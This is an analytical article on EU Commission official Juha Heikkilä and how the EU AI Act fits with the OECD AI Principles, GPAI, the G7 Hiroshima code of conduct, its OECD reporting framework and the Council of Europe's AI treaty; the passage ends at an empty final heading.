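# Juha Heikkilä on the EU's part in the G7 Hiroshima Process, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the Council of Europe's AI treaty

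## Heikkilä's post and the international frameworks he deals with

Juha Heikkilä is an official of the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, which he advises on international aspects of artificial intelligence (AI). The EU has a binding law on AI, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It also belongs to several international groups that have written principles and codes of conduct for AI. Heikkilä takes part in the Commission's dealings with other governments on AI and explains EU law to foreign audiences, many of them from countries that have preferred voluntary measures.

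Four international arrangements matter most for judging what Heikkilä has said: the OECD AI Principles, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), the G7's Hiroshima Process and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. They differ a good deal in who belongs to them and what happens to a member that ignores them.

### From linguistics to the Commission

Heikkilä trained as a linguist, holds a doctorate from Cambridge and did research at the University of Helsinki on computational linguistics and large collections of text. He became head of the Commission's Robotics and Artificial Intelligence unit in 2014, according to Knowledge4Innovation's *Juha Heikkilä*, an old biographical note that still lists this as his current job.

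His profile on the OECD's AI website, *Juha Heikkilä*, gives the fullest account of what he did there. His unit played a large part in the Commission's 2018 AI strategy and in the Coordinated Plan on AI, and it worked with the High-Level Expert Group on AI, the Commission's outside advisers. He also oversaw a funding programme that included a €700 million partnership with the robotics industry. The unit also contributed to the part of the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI that covered research and investment, which the Commission called the "ecosystem of excellence". The White Paper's other part, on trust, led to the AI Act. So Heikkilä worked on research funding before he became one of the people who explain the regulation abroad.

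Heikkilä is currently Adviser for International Aspects of Artificial Intelligence in DG CONNECT, the directorate-general for digital policy. The Publications Office of the EU's *EU Whoiswho* (2025) lists the AI Office, which implements the AI Act, as a directorate of the same department. He also belongs to ONE AI, the OECD's network of AI experts, and to its Expert Group on AI Futures.

It is unconfirmed whether he still held the post in late 2026. His OECD profile is undated, and its heading still lists him as a head of unit while the text below lists him as an adviser. His last dated appearance as an adviser was on 10 July 2025. In June 2026 the EU appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, as its AI envoy (Stan, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*). That is a different title, and the appointment is not evidence that Heikkilä has left.

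### Four frameworks and one law

Heikkilä has pointed out that "governance" is used loosely in this field. On a panel in July 2025, recorded in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), he distinguished international principles, codes and recommendations from the rules, soft or hard, that apply within a jurisdiction. This difference determines whether anybody can monitor and enforce compliance.

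The OECD's AI Principles are the oldest of the four frameworks. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted them in 2019 and revised them in 2024, by which time 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had adhered to them. One part covers values such as transparency and accountability, and the other covers national policy in areas such as research, data and computing power. The principles are not legally binding and have influence because others copy them. The G20 agreed its own AI principles in 2019 after discussions at the OECD, and Japan's 2025 AI law draws on the OECD text. The OECD also keeps a database of the AI policies of 72 jurisdictions so that governments can compare themselves with one another, but a government that falls short faces no penalty.

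GPAI is a body and has no rulebook. It grew out of G7 discussions and began work in 2020, with the EU as a founding member, to bring governments and experts together on practical AI projects. In July 2024 it joined forces with the OECD. Lucia Russo, an OECD economist, put its membership at 44 in June 2025, six of them countries outside the OECD, among them India, Brazil and Senegal. Membership commits a government to take part in joint work and to little else. (Writers on the AI Act often use the same four letters for "general-purpose AI", which has nothing to do with the partnership.)

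G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, in response to ChatGPT and similar systems. By December their digital ministers had endorsed a package with two main texts, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both in detail. The twelve guiding principles address everyone who designs, supplies or uses advanced AI. The code of conduct, agreed in October 2023, turns eleven of them into more specific actions for developers, leaving out the one on responsible use. Developers should, for instance, test their systems by having people attack them before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish what the systems can and cannot do, protect them against theft, and work on ways to mark AI-generated content. The G7 wrote only of the most advanced systems, including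 "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems", and avoided a strict definition of the technology.

All of this is voluntary, but CSIS points out that the code can still have some legal effect, because private contracts can refer to it and a court could consider it when deciding who is liable for harm. Support also extends beyond the G7 through a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, which formed in May 2024 to back the principles and the code. Since 2025, companies have been able to use the reporting framework, a questionnaire run by the OECD, to state publicly how they apply the code.

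The Framework Convention is the only treaty among the four. The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the EU, with 46 member states to the EU's 27, and its main concerns are human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its name is easily confused with that of the European Council, the EU body in which heads of state or government meet. A Japanese vice minister mixed up the names at a Geneva panel in May 2024, congratulating fellow panellist Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who had chaired the negotiations, on the convention of the "European Council" (transcript in Digital Watch, *State of play of major global AI Governance processes*, 2024). Schneider explained that 57 states had negotiated at the start and that any country may join if it cares about the three values in the treaty's title.

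According to Schneider, the drafters wanted to make sure that existing human rights protections still hold when a government or company uses AI, not to create new rights. The treaty calls for transparency, assessments of risk and impact, and remedies when the use of AI violates someone's rights. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in September 2024. It binds only the states that ratify it, and affects companies through those states' new or existing laws. These states report on their progress to a conference of the parties, which cannot impose fines.

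Against these four stands the AI Act. The moderator in Geneva called it a directive, which in EU law would have left each country to write its own version. Heikkilä corrected this: it is a regulation, and applies directly and equally in all 27 member states. It also applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act follows what officials call a risk-based approach, with duties that grow with the harm a use could do:

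- It bans a few practices outright, such as the scoring of citizens by their social behaviour.
- It allows high-risk uses, for example in hiring or credit decisions, on condition that the provider meets requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.
- For some other systems it asks only for openness, so that people know they are talking to a machine.
- It leaves the rest alone. Heikkilä has put that share at 80 or even 85 per cent of AI systems, on the Commission's own estimate.

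General-purpose AI models, which are large models that can serve many uses, have separate rules. Every provider must meet transparency requirements. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act as adopted presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which is separate from the Hiroshima code of conduct, helps providers show that they comply with these rules.

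Enforcement is split the same way, with national authorities supervising AI systems and the AI Office supervising general-purpose models. In Geneva, Heikkilä described national "notified bodies" that check high-risk systems before anyone may sell them. This is a simplification, because providers do the check themselves for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The AI Office had about 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Its full powers over general-purpose models were due in August 2026, when companies would have to answer its requests for information and, if necessary, give it access to their models.

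| Instrument | Who takes it on | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Governments, by choice | National policy in line with shared values | Nobody enforces; the OECD collects national policies |
| GPAI | 44 members | Joint work, no rules of conduct | Nobody; there is nothing to enforce |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | Developers of advanced AI, by choice | Eleven actions on testing, security and openness | Companies report on themselves |
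| Framework Convention | States that ratify it | Protection of rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is in use | A conference of the parties |
| AI Act | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Duties graded by risk | National authorities and the AI Office |

In May 2024 Heikkilä gave the AI Act's timetable as six months for the bans, twelve for general-purpose models, and 24 or 36 for high-risk systems. Two years later the EU rolled back parts of the Act, with help from Siemens according to Stan, so Heikkilä's dates for high-risk systems may no longer hold.

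### Where he spoke and what survives of it

The four occasions below are those for which a transcript or summary of Heikkilä's public remarks on these frameworks is at hand. The list is surely incomplete, since the G7 negotiated the Hiroshima code in 2023 and an official with his duties will have spoken about such work that year and since.

On 29 May 2024 he sat on a panel in Geneva at the AI Governance Day of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Nearly all of his first answer concerned the AI Act. In his second, he briefly discussed international matters. He said that each jurisdiction will choose the method that suits it and that the EU has chosen hard law, but that it would be important for the different national approaches to be compatible with the international one. He did not name any of the four frameworks, although the Japanese and Swiss speakers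 beside him had just described two of them at length. The transcript is machine-made and unreliable on names (Heikkilä becomes "Yuhua Haikila"), but ITU's own report, *AI Governance Day*, confirms some of his wording, including the remark that "trust is the sine qua non for uptake". The remark about compatibility appears only in the transcript.

The second occasion was an online seminar on 19 March 2025, which survives only in a summary, the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation's *EU-Japan Digital Partnership Webinar*. He presented EU policy as three pillars: excellence, trust and international cooperation, with Japan as a key partner in the third. The moderator asked him why the EU appeared to be turning from regulation towards innovation, and whether its plans to simplify its rules would affect the AI Act. The summary records these questions but not his answers, which is the most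 regrettable gap in the record given what happened to the Act in 2026.

Heikkilä spoke most fully about international frameworks on 26 June 2025, at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy. There are two versions of what he said. IGF's *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025) contains the forum's own captions, which come with a warning that they are not authoritative. The other version is Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025). They agree on the substance but differ on details. In the captions, the moderator only asks Heikkilä for the EU's priorities. In Digital Watch's version, the moderator first raises the complaint that the AI Act is too strict, which explains why Heikkilä opens by defending it. In one version he says the EU builds coalitions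 with those who share its aims, and in the other he says only that it has colleagues who share them. Digital Watch's version also garbles his remarks on the United Nations and attributes the end of his first answer to another speaker. In both versions Heikkilä, who spent years running a research budget, says it is "a common misconception that we only do regulation".

The last occasion was the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 10 July 2025, where he spoke about trust, following up on commitments and the number of initiatives. Only one transcript is at hand, and it attributes the opening of one of his answers to the moderator. The accompanying report makes a worse error, crediting one panellist's account of AI risks to another. Paraphrase is safer than quotation for this session, and wherever two versions of his words differ.

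Even with better transcripts, it would be unclear whose views these are. Heikkilä spoke each time as a Commission official, often using "we", so his remarks may not show what he thinks privately. They are also not formal positions of the Commission, which sets those out in its own documents. The summary of the Japanese seminar includes a notice that the opinions in it do not necessarily reflect those of the EU.

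## Why he says the EU takes part, and the Council of Europe treaty as a test

In June 2025, Heikkilä gave his fullest explanation of why the EU joins international talks on AI, recorded in IGF's captions. He argued that many of the problems AI raises cross borders, so cooperation is necessary and useful. He said the EU takes part to promote its aims, chiefly a global level playing field for AI that is trustworthy and "human-centric", meaning roughly that it serves people and respects their rights. The EU also wants any declarations and conclusions to be compatible with its own strategy and regulation, to avoid taking on conflicting international commitments.

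Heikkilä could have made more of the concern about compatibility, which is more particular to the EU than the wish to promote its aims, something any government would profess. A government with few rules on AI can sign almost any declaration without changing anything at home. The EU has a detailed law that applies in 27 countries, and changing it takes the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. If the EU signed a text that contradicted the AI Act, it would have to break its commitment or amend the law. It is much easier to take part in the drafting and try to prevent the contradiction.

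He defends the AI Act out of a similar worry. He told the same audience that the member states would have regulated AI even without the Act, and that uniform rules had spared the EU a patchwork of national laws. Nobody can pass one law for the whole world, so the closest international equivalent is a set of texts that at least do not contradict each other.

### Trust, and the share of AI that the Act leaves alone

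Heikkilä also believes that rules help AI to spread. According to ITU, he argued in Geneva in May 2024 that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that nobody benefits from AI that is not adopted. This responds to the view that regulation hinders innovation. If distrust holds people back, a law that makes AI more trustworthy should increase its use.

The argument depends on regulation raising trust, and Heikkilä gave no evidence that it does. People also use plenty of technology they distrust, so trust is not strictly necessary. The argument is more convincing for organisations than for individuals. A hospital or a bank has to answer for its failures, and may well hesitate to rely on a system that nobody has checked. Ansgar Koene of the consultancy EY, who spoke on the same IGF panel, said that clients moving AI from trials into critical work need confidence in how they govern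 it. EY has an interest in saying so because it advises companies on AI governance, but the claim is plausible.

Heikkilä called the Act innovation-friendly because the Commission estimates that it leaves 80 or even 85 per cent of AI systems unaffected. He did not say how the Commission arrived at the figure, and nobody on the panel asked, so an outsider cannot tell which systems the Commission counted or what it meant by "unaffected".

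Even if the figure is right, it counts systems, so a spam filter has the same weight as a hiring tool that screens millions of applicants. It does not measure how heavy the duties are for the remaining 15 or 20 per cent, which is what a company selling hiring tools wants to know. It also leaves out the general-purpose models underneath many systems. A simple writing assistant may have no duties of its own while the model it runs on falls under the Act's separate rules for such models. The estimate is a fair answer to people who think the EU regulates all AI, but not to those who think it regulates some AI too heavily.

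### A treaty he has not discussed

The Framework Convention is the best test of the aim of compatibility, because a treaty that conflicted with the AI Act would leave the EU with two incompatible legal obligations. If a voluntary code conflicted with the Act, the EU could follow the Act and suffer some embarrassment.

Heikkilä has made no known public remark on the treaty. When he listed the EU's international work at the IGF, he mentioned the G7, the G20, GPAI, the OECD, the network of AI safety institutes, the AI summits and the UN, but not the Council of Europe. Only three weeks earlier, the Commission had proposed that the EU become a party to the treaty. The omission may mean nothing, since the moderator said at the end that the speakers had received their questions at midnight. The positions on the treaty described below are those of the Commission and others, and he may not share them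 in every detail.

### How the Commission negotiated

The Commission negotiated for the EU and needed a mandate from the member states to do so. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study that draws on interviews, reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks in 2022, when the AI Act was still at a critical stage in the EU's legislature. The mandate came in November 2022, and negotiations began in earnest the following spring.

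According to Hoxtell, the Commission wanted to prevent the treaty from conflicting with the AI Act and to put its own regulatory philosophy into the treaty. Heikkilä gave the same two reasons at the IGF, which is good evidence that he was describing how the Commission really behaves, at least in this case.

The other dominant party was the United States. The Biden administration hoped that democracies could agree on how governments should and should not use AI. But Congress was still debating its own approach, and American negotiators did not want a treaty to get ahead of it, so they pressed for one that set out general principles and covered only the public sector. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also wanted flexibility, especially over private companies.

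The Commission resisted less than one might expect. Like Germany, France, Spain and several other member states, it cared more about getting many countries to join than about an ambitious text. It could accept a weaker text because EU officials knew that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the EU's obligations under the treaty, and that a loose treaty would not weaken the Act.

### What went into the text

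The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the document that started the EU's ratification, lists what the treaty and the AI Act have in common. Both follow a risk-based approach. Under the treaty, states adjust their measures to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Both texts provide for telling people when they are dealing with a machine, identifying AI-generated content, keeping records and assessing risks. They also allow developers to experiment in controlled environments.

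Not all of this is the AI Act's influence. The treaty and the Act define an AI system in the same way because both took the definition from the OECD, which last updated it in November 2023. The treaty is also much weaker on forbidden uses, since it only asks each state to consider whether it needs bans or moratoria, while the Act prohibits a list of practices for everyone. Parona, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act*, finds many convergences between the two as well as "certain undeniable divergences".

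Private companies were the hardest subject in the negotiations. Mario Hernández Ramos, a Spanish constitutional lawyer who chairs the Council of Europe's AI committee, writes in *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention* (2025) that the dispute nearly derailed the talks. The committee had to adopt the text by consensus, so a majority could not overrule the objectors. It reached a compromise on the evening of 14 March 2024, the last day of its final session.

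Under the compromise, a state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it ratifies, it declares whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main chapters to these companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists declarations by Norway, which will apply the main chapters to private companies, and Ukraine, which will take other measures.

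States need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security interests, although such activities must still respect international human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, which remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU's founding treaties. A stricter treaty would therefore have required something that the EU could not deliver through the AI Act.

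### Using the AI Act to carry out the treaty

EU law gives the Union exclusive power to conclude an international agreement that may affect common EU rules. The Commission argued that the Council of Europe's AI treaty could affect the AI Act because the two largely overlap. It concluded that the EU should join the treaty without its member states and carry it out mainly through the Act.

The governments of the member states accepted this. They vote in the Council of the European Union, a third body with a similar name. Its *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that the EU will implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, such as the rules on data protection and discrimination. The EU also declared that it would apply the treaty's main chapters to private companies, again through the Act. Under a clause taken from the Commission's proposal, the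 division of powers in each later agreement will need its own assessment.

So the EU means to meet its obligations with laws it already has, and on paper this creates no conflict of the kind Heikkilä wants to avoid. But those laws may not be enough. De Conca argues in *Retroactive Implementation* that the AI Act is the wrong instrument for a human rights treaty because it is a product safety regulation, which suits hazards that technical and procedural measures can deal with. De Conca also objects that the Act relies heavily on technical standards, gives individuals no rights and offers few remedies, whereas the treaty requires accessible and effective remedies for people whose rights AI has violated.

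The Commission disagrees, and lists a right to obtain information and to complain to an authority among the things the treaty and the Act share. Other EU laws can also fill some gaps, since data protection law gives individuals rights. De Conca's objection is still a serious one, because the Commission's argument depends on the Act being the main way the EU carries out the treaty. If De Conca is right, the two texts are compatible in that the EU can obey both, but the Act falls short of the treaty's purpose.

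When the EU rolled back parts of the AI Act in 2026, it also changed its main tool for keeping its promises under the treaty. The treaty's wording is so general that it probably allows such changes, but that also means it does little to hold the EU to its current standard.

The Council of Europe has a separate, voluntary tool for putting the treaty into practice, the Human Rights, Democracy, and Rule of Law Impact Assessment (HUDERIA). It helps public bodies and companies work out how an AI system could affect people's rights, from its design to its use. GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a policy brief that Hoxtell also wrote, proposes three tiers, with the treaty's principles at the top, a risk-management framework like HUDERIA in the middle to guide legislation, and the AI Act at the bottom as a compliance tool.

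Whether the tiers match matters a good deal to organisations in the EU, because the AI Act has its own procedures. For example, some users of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights. If HUDERIA covers similar questions in a different form, a public body that wants to use both will do much of the work twice. The Council's decision does not mention HUDERIA, so it does not oblige the EU to use HUDERIA or align it with the Act.

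### Whether the looser text was worth it

Critics say the negotiators gave away too much. Civil society groups, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, warned during the talks that without enforceable rights the treaty could become a declaration of principles. They wanted independent oversight and explicit bans on unacceptable uses. Hoxtell thinks the exemptions for private companies and national security will probably make the treaty less effective. The GPPi policy brief adds that these exemptions cover the uses that matter most for people's rights, and that the treaty has no clear way to check whether states comply.

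The treaty's weakness on private companies seems not to come from the EU's insistence on compatibility. The AI Act already regulates companies, so a treaty with firm duties for them would have suited the EU well, and the pressure against such duties came from the United States and its supporters. The Act did make it easier for the Commission to give way, because people in the EU were already protected. The people left with less protection were mainly those in countries without such a law. The EU's insistence on compatibility is a better explanation for the treaty's national security exemption, which matches a limit in EU law.

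Hernández Ramos defends the result. European lawyers are used to fundamental rights binding private parties as well, but he says that some of the other countries' legal systems had no place for this idea. Europeans could not expect those countries to give up their legal traditions, so agreement was possible only on general principles that each state could develop for itself. Since the committee worked by consensus, the alternative was no treaty. He considers the compromise much better than leaving the main Western democracies with fragmented national laws. As chair of the committee, he is not a neutral judge, but his account of the choice agrees with Hoxtell's.

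This defence depends on countries joining the treaty. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament consented on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. The Council of the EU adopted its decision on 21 April, and the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău, the capital of Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

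In late October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. The treaty was not in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council. The EU has joined in place of its own 27 members, so unless it changes its approach, the three must come from the other 19 countries in the Council of Europe. Fifteen of these have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, so the threshold is achievable.

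Hernández Ramos expected the first ratification to lead quickly to many more, because only countries that have ratified may help write the rules of the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the treaty. Five months after the EU ratified, this had not happened.

Those rules also matter to the EU because the Conference will be able to recommend how states should interpret the treaty and to consider amendments, so a text that is compatible with the AI Act now could later diverge from it. The EU will therefore ask for 27 votes, one for each member state. If the treaty entered into force with the minimum of five parties, the EU would have 27 votes and the other parties would have four in total. The others may not welcome this, and they must agree to the rules by consensus. If the EU does not get its 27 votes, the Commission is to propose that the member states join alongside it.

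The looser text was supposed to attract countries outside Europe, and the database lists five as signatories: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of the five has ratified the treaty. GPPi considers it highly unlikely that the United States will do so under President Trump, and warns that other countries may follow its example.

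## Whether the Hiroshima code and EU law fit together

At the IGF in June 2025, Heikkilä said that international work on AI governance could look almost chaotic but had some constants, such as the risk-based approach. According to the IGF's captions, he said this approach is the foundation of the AI Act and also appears in the Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct. He concluded that there was "some common ground" and that further convergence would be desirable in the long run.

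He is right about the wording. Under the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, developers should take the listed actions "in line with a risk-based approach". But the phrase means something different in each text. In the AI Act, lawmakers decided which uses and models are risky and attached duties to them, while the Hiroshima code leaves each developer to judge how risky its own system is and how much to do about it. Two companies with similar models could reach opposite conclusions and both say they follow the code.

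Heikkilä is aware of the difference in legal force. According to Digital Watch's transcript, two weeks later he distinguished international codes from rules within a jurisdiction and said their differences in enforcement were a challenge in itself, which technical progress complicates but did not create. Together, his two remarks amount to the modest claim that the texts share an approach but differ in whether they are binding. This could still help developers a good deal, because interoperability only requires that largely the same work satisfy different rules, which is possible with a voluntary code and a law.

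### Two duties in four texts

A company might train a general-purpose AI model above the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk and want to offer it in the EU, while also supporting the Hiroshima code and filling in the OECD's questionnaire. Before release, it would have to find out what harm the model could do. After release, something would probably go wrong, and the company would have to decide whom to tell.

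| Text | Risk assessment before release | Incidents after release |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | Test the model and reduce the risks, voluntarily | Watch for misuse and share information, voluntarily |
| Reporting framework | Describe in public how the company decides on a release | Describe in public how the company handles incident reports |
| AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risk, by law | Report serious incidents to the authorities, by law |
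| Code of practice | A way to show that the assessment meets the Act's requirements | A way to show that the reporting does |

The company might hire biologists to test whether the model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The Hiroshima code recommends this kind of testing, and it addresses a systemic risk under the Act. At a webinar for Japanese companies, summarised in the University of Tokyo's *Dealing with the Brussels Effect* (2025), Fumiko Kudo of the University of Osaka cited lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons as an example of such a risk. The company can run the test once, use the results to meet its legal duty and describe the method in its report to the OECD.

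The code of practice makes this easier. Heikkilä said in July 2025 that its drafters wanted it to reflect current good practice in the industry, and that signatories can sometimes choose how to implement safeguards. He also said that following the code creates a presumption of compliance, which slightly overstates its legal effect. The AI Act lets providers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance but reserves the formal presumption for European technical standards.

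The duties under the Hiroshima code and EU law differ once the results are in. If the biologists find that the model helps somewhat, the code leaves the company to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the questionnaire in use since May 2026, includes questions about when the company considers a severe risk "unreasonable" and about who may approve a release and on what evidence. The company can answer both by describing its general procedures, without revealing what the biologists found. The duty under EU law concerns the particular model. Once the AI Office's full powers apply, it can ask what the biologists found, and a company that breaks the rules risks a large fine.

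If a user gets the model to help attack a hospital's computers and patients are harmed, the company's engineers would block the user, work out why the safeguards failed and write up the case. All four texts give them a reason to do this, and one internal record would be enough for all four.

The Act and the Hiroshima code differ on who receives incident reports, whether anybody enforces reporting and what happens afterwards. These are three of the seven dimensions of incident reporting systems that Wei and Heim (2025) distinguish in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Under the Act, a company must tell the authorities about a serious incident, and they can follow it up. The Hiroshima code, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) summarise it in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, encourages the company to share information with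 industry, governments, academia and the public, but nobody can require it to do so.

The reporting framework is looser still. The company says whether it has ways of receiving and sharing incident reports, and can answer "No", but it does not report the attack itself there.

A company that meets both legal duties has done most of the corresponding work under the Hiroshima code, though it would still have more to do because the code also covers matters such as using AI against climate change and disease. But a company could follow the code in good faith and still break EU law, for example by telling other developers about the attack but not the authorities.

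This example is easy because the code and the law both clearly cover the company. Many Japanese companies adapt models that others have built, so they need to know when an adapted model counts as a new one. Draft EU guidelines of April 2025 set thresholds for this, based on the computing power used in the adaptation. EU law also has a threshold for systemic risk, which the Hiroshima code does not. At the Tokyo webinar, Kazuhiro Yoshinaga of the electronics company NEC welcomed the clarity of the guidelines, but he worried that a company adapting a model just below the systemic-risk threshold might push it over and become responsible for the whole model.

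### What other people make of the fit

Habuka and Socol de la Osa are more positive. They searched the G7 members' own documents, including the AI Act, Japan's guidelines for business and a voluntary Canadian code, for sections or articles that correspond to the items of the Hiroshima code. They found a high degree of interoperability.

Their method shows that the G7 governments worry about the same things, but a match only means that two texts deal with the same subject. The two duties in the example above would count as a match, although one text requires a report to the authorities and the other recommends sharing information. The Hiroshima code's vagueness also makes a match more likely, much as the loose wording of the Council of Europe's treaty made it easy to reconcile with the AI Act. Habuka and Socol de la Osa say that the code's lack of specificity limits its practical use, and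 they want the G7 to add a common vocabulary and clear formats for sharing information about incidents. They wrote before the EU had finished its code of practice, in which they thought the EU could refer to the Hiroshima code or adopt its content.

Yoichi Iida of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, who opened the Tokyo webinar on 12 May 2025 and moderated Heikkilä's IGF panel the following month, was more sceptical. He said the EU had been active on the Hiroshima Process at G7 talks the week before. But he was concerned about the process's interoperability with the AI Act, and suggested that the parties might differ in their interpretations and positions. He personally thought many elements of the Act were excessive.

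The University of Tokyo's summary mentions no provision of the Act that Iida thought incompatible with the Hiroshima code, which makes his concern hard to test. He may have meant mainly that the Act requires too much. That would be a serious objection, but a law can require more than a voluntary code without contradicting it. He was more positive at the IGF, where he said Japanese companies had been impressed by how open the drafting of the code of practice was and how far the text reflected their comments. Kudo said that Japanese experts had asked the EU to clarify the position of companies that adapt models, and that the draft guidelines did so. In these cases, the Commission's consultation made the rules easier for foreign companies to use. Such consultation is a more practical route to interoperability than agreeing on a shared phrase about risk.

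Melinda Claybaugh, who works on privacy and AI policy at Meta, told the same IGF panel that the frameworks were already similar and coherent at a high level. She wanted governments to connect their existing principles instead of adding more, because fragmented approaches hurt companies whose technology crosses borders. Meta has an obvious interest in fewer and lighter rules, but her description still supports Heikkilä's claim about common ground. It also shows the limits of that claim, because if the principles already agree, fragmentation must come from the detailed rules, and the Hiroshima code offers few details that could serve as a common standard.

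Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, objects to relying on voluntary measures at all. On the July panel he said it was striking that there were more regulations on the food safety of dumplings than on advanced AI. He called for binding rules, especially for the most powerful systems, and pointed to China, where developers must register generative AI with the government and pass safety and security assessments before offering it to the public. He also argued that the industry alone should not decide what is safe.

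Tse has identified the main weakness of the Hiroshima code, which is that each company sets its own limit for acceptable risk. The AI Act goes some way towards what he wants, but it does not go as far as the Chinese system he described, because a company can release a general-purpose model in the EU without first getting the AI Office's approval.

*Diverging paths to AI governance*, a World Economic Forum article by Callegari and Alaamer, argues that the voluntary Hiroshima Process can connect national systems without replacing them. The process also gives countries that are still building their AI institutions something to follow before they pass laws. For a country with no AI law, the realistic choice may well be between a voluntary code and nothing. The EU already has a law, so the code is useful to the EU mainly because it influences companies and governments elsewhere.

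### What companies have reported

Heikkilä thinks that compliance with voluntary codes should be checked. In July 2025 he said that trust depends on knowing whether and how far people have put measures into practice, and how well those measures work. He said that legislation has this follow-up built in, but "softer approaches" need it too. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records the same point.

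In 2024 the G7 had already asked the OECD to develop ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Hiroshima code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025. Organisations answer questions in seven sections, on subjects including risk, security and the benefits of AI for society, and are supposed to answer them again every year.

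Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD checks that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, then publishes its report in full. The OECD does not assess or verify the substance, and listing an organisation does not certify that it complies with the code. The OECD may remove an organisation that gives false information or acts contrary to its report, but without checking the substance, it would probably have to learn of such a case from someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee.

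Iida told the IGF that 20 companies had published reports on 22 April 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* counts 19 organisations in that first batch, and the total reached 20 by June. The organisations included a school, Fayston Preparatory, as well as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which analyses the 20 reports, gives some support to the idea of common ground. Organisations classified risks broadly in line with texts such as the OECD AI Principles and the AI Act. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds at which a model's abilities trigger extra safeguards. Other practices varied more. Companies that serve consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Only a few larger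 companies were trying out technical marks for AI-generated content. Several participants said that writing the report had helped their staff sort out who was responsible for what.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025 and were less impressed. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. They were hard to compare because thirteen described practices across the whole company, one concentrated on specific models and ten mixed the two. Organisations described their testing but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Some of the largest developers mainly pointed readers to documents they had published elsewhere.

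These reports fall well short of what Heikkilä asked for. They list the measures organisations say they have, but give little evidence that the measures are in use and almost none that they work. Iida, who supports the framework, admitted at the IGF that the reports were a little difficult to read and understand.

### What changed in 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. According to a guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, it keeps the seven sections but replaces the free text with a mixture of multiple-choice and written answers. It also indicates which questions suit companies that build models, companies that build applications on them and organisations that only use AI. New questions cover AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision, and how an organisation limits, monitors and interrupts them.

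The revision brings the framework a little closer to EU law. Organisations can now tick the EU's code of practice and the Framework Convention among the standards they use. A tick helps a reader see that a company's work for the EU also underlies its Hiroshima report. It has no legal effect, and the company must still complete each procedure separately.

The new format should make reports easier to compare, which addresses one of the main complaints. It does less to make them reliable. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that reports show which parts an independent auditor has checked, when, and with what findings. Version 2.0 has a question about whether outsiders help to test the organisation's systems, but none about whether anybody has audited the answers.

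Participation may grow considerably. The Japanese ministry counted 25 participating organisations on 1 May 2026 and 57 that had pledged to use the new version when it was launched. The OECD's list (2026) includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic and Google, which reported in the first round, are not on it, though they may still submit reports. Meta is also absent, despite Claybaugh's call to connect the existing frameworks.

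### Follow-up and the burden on developers

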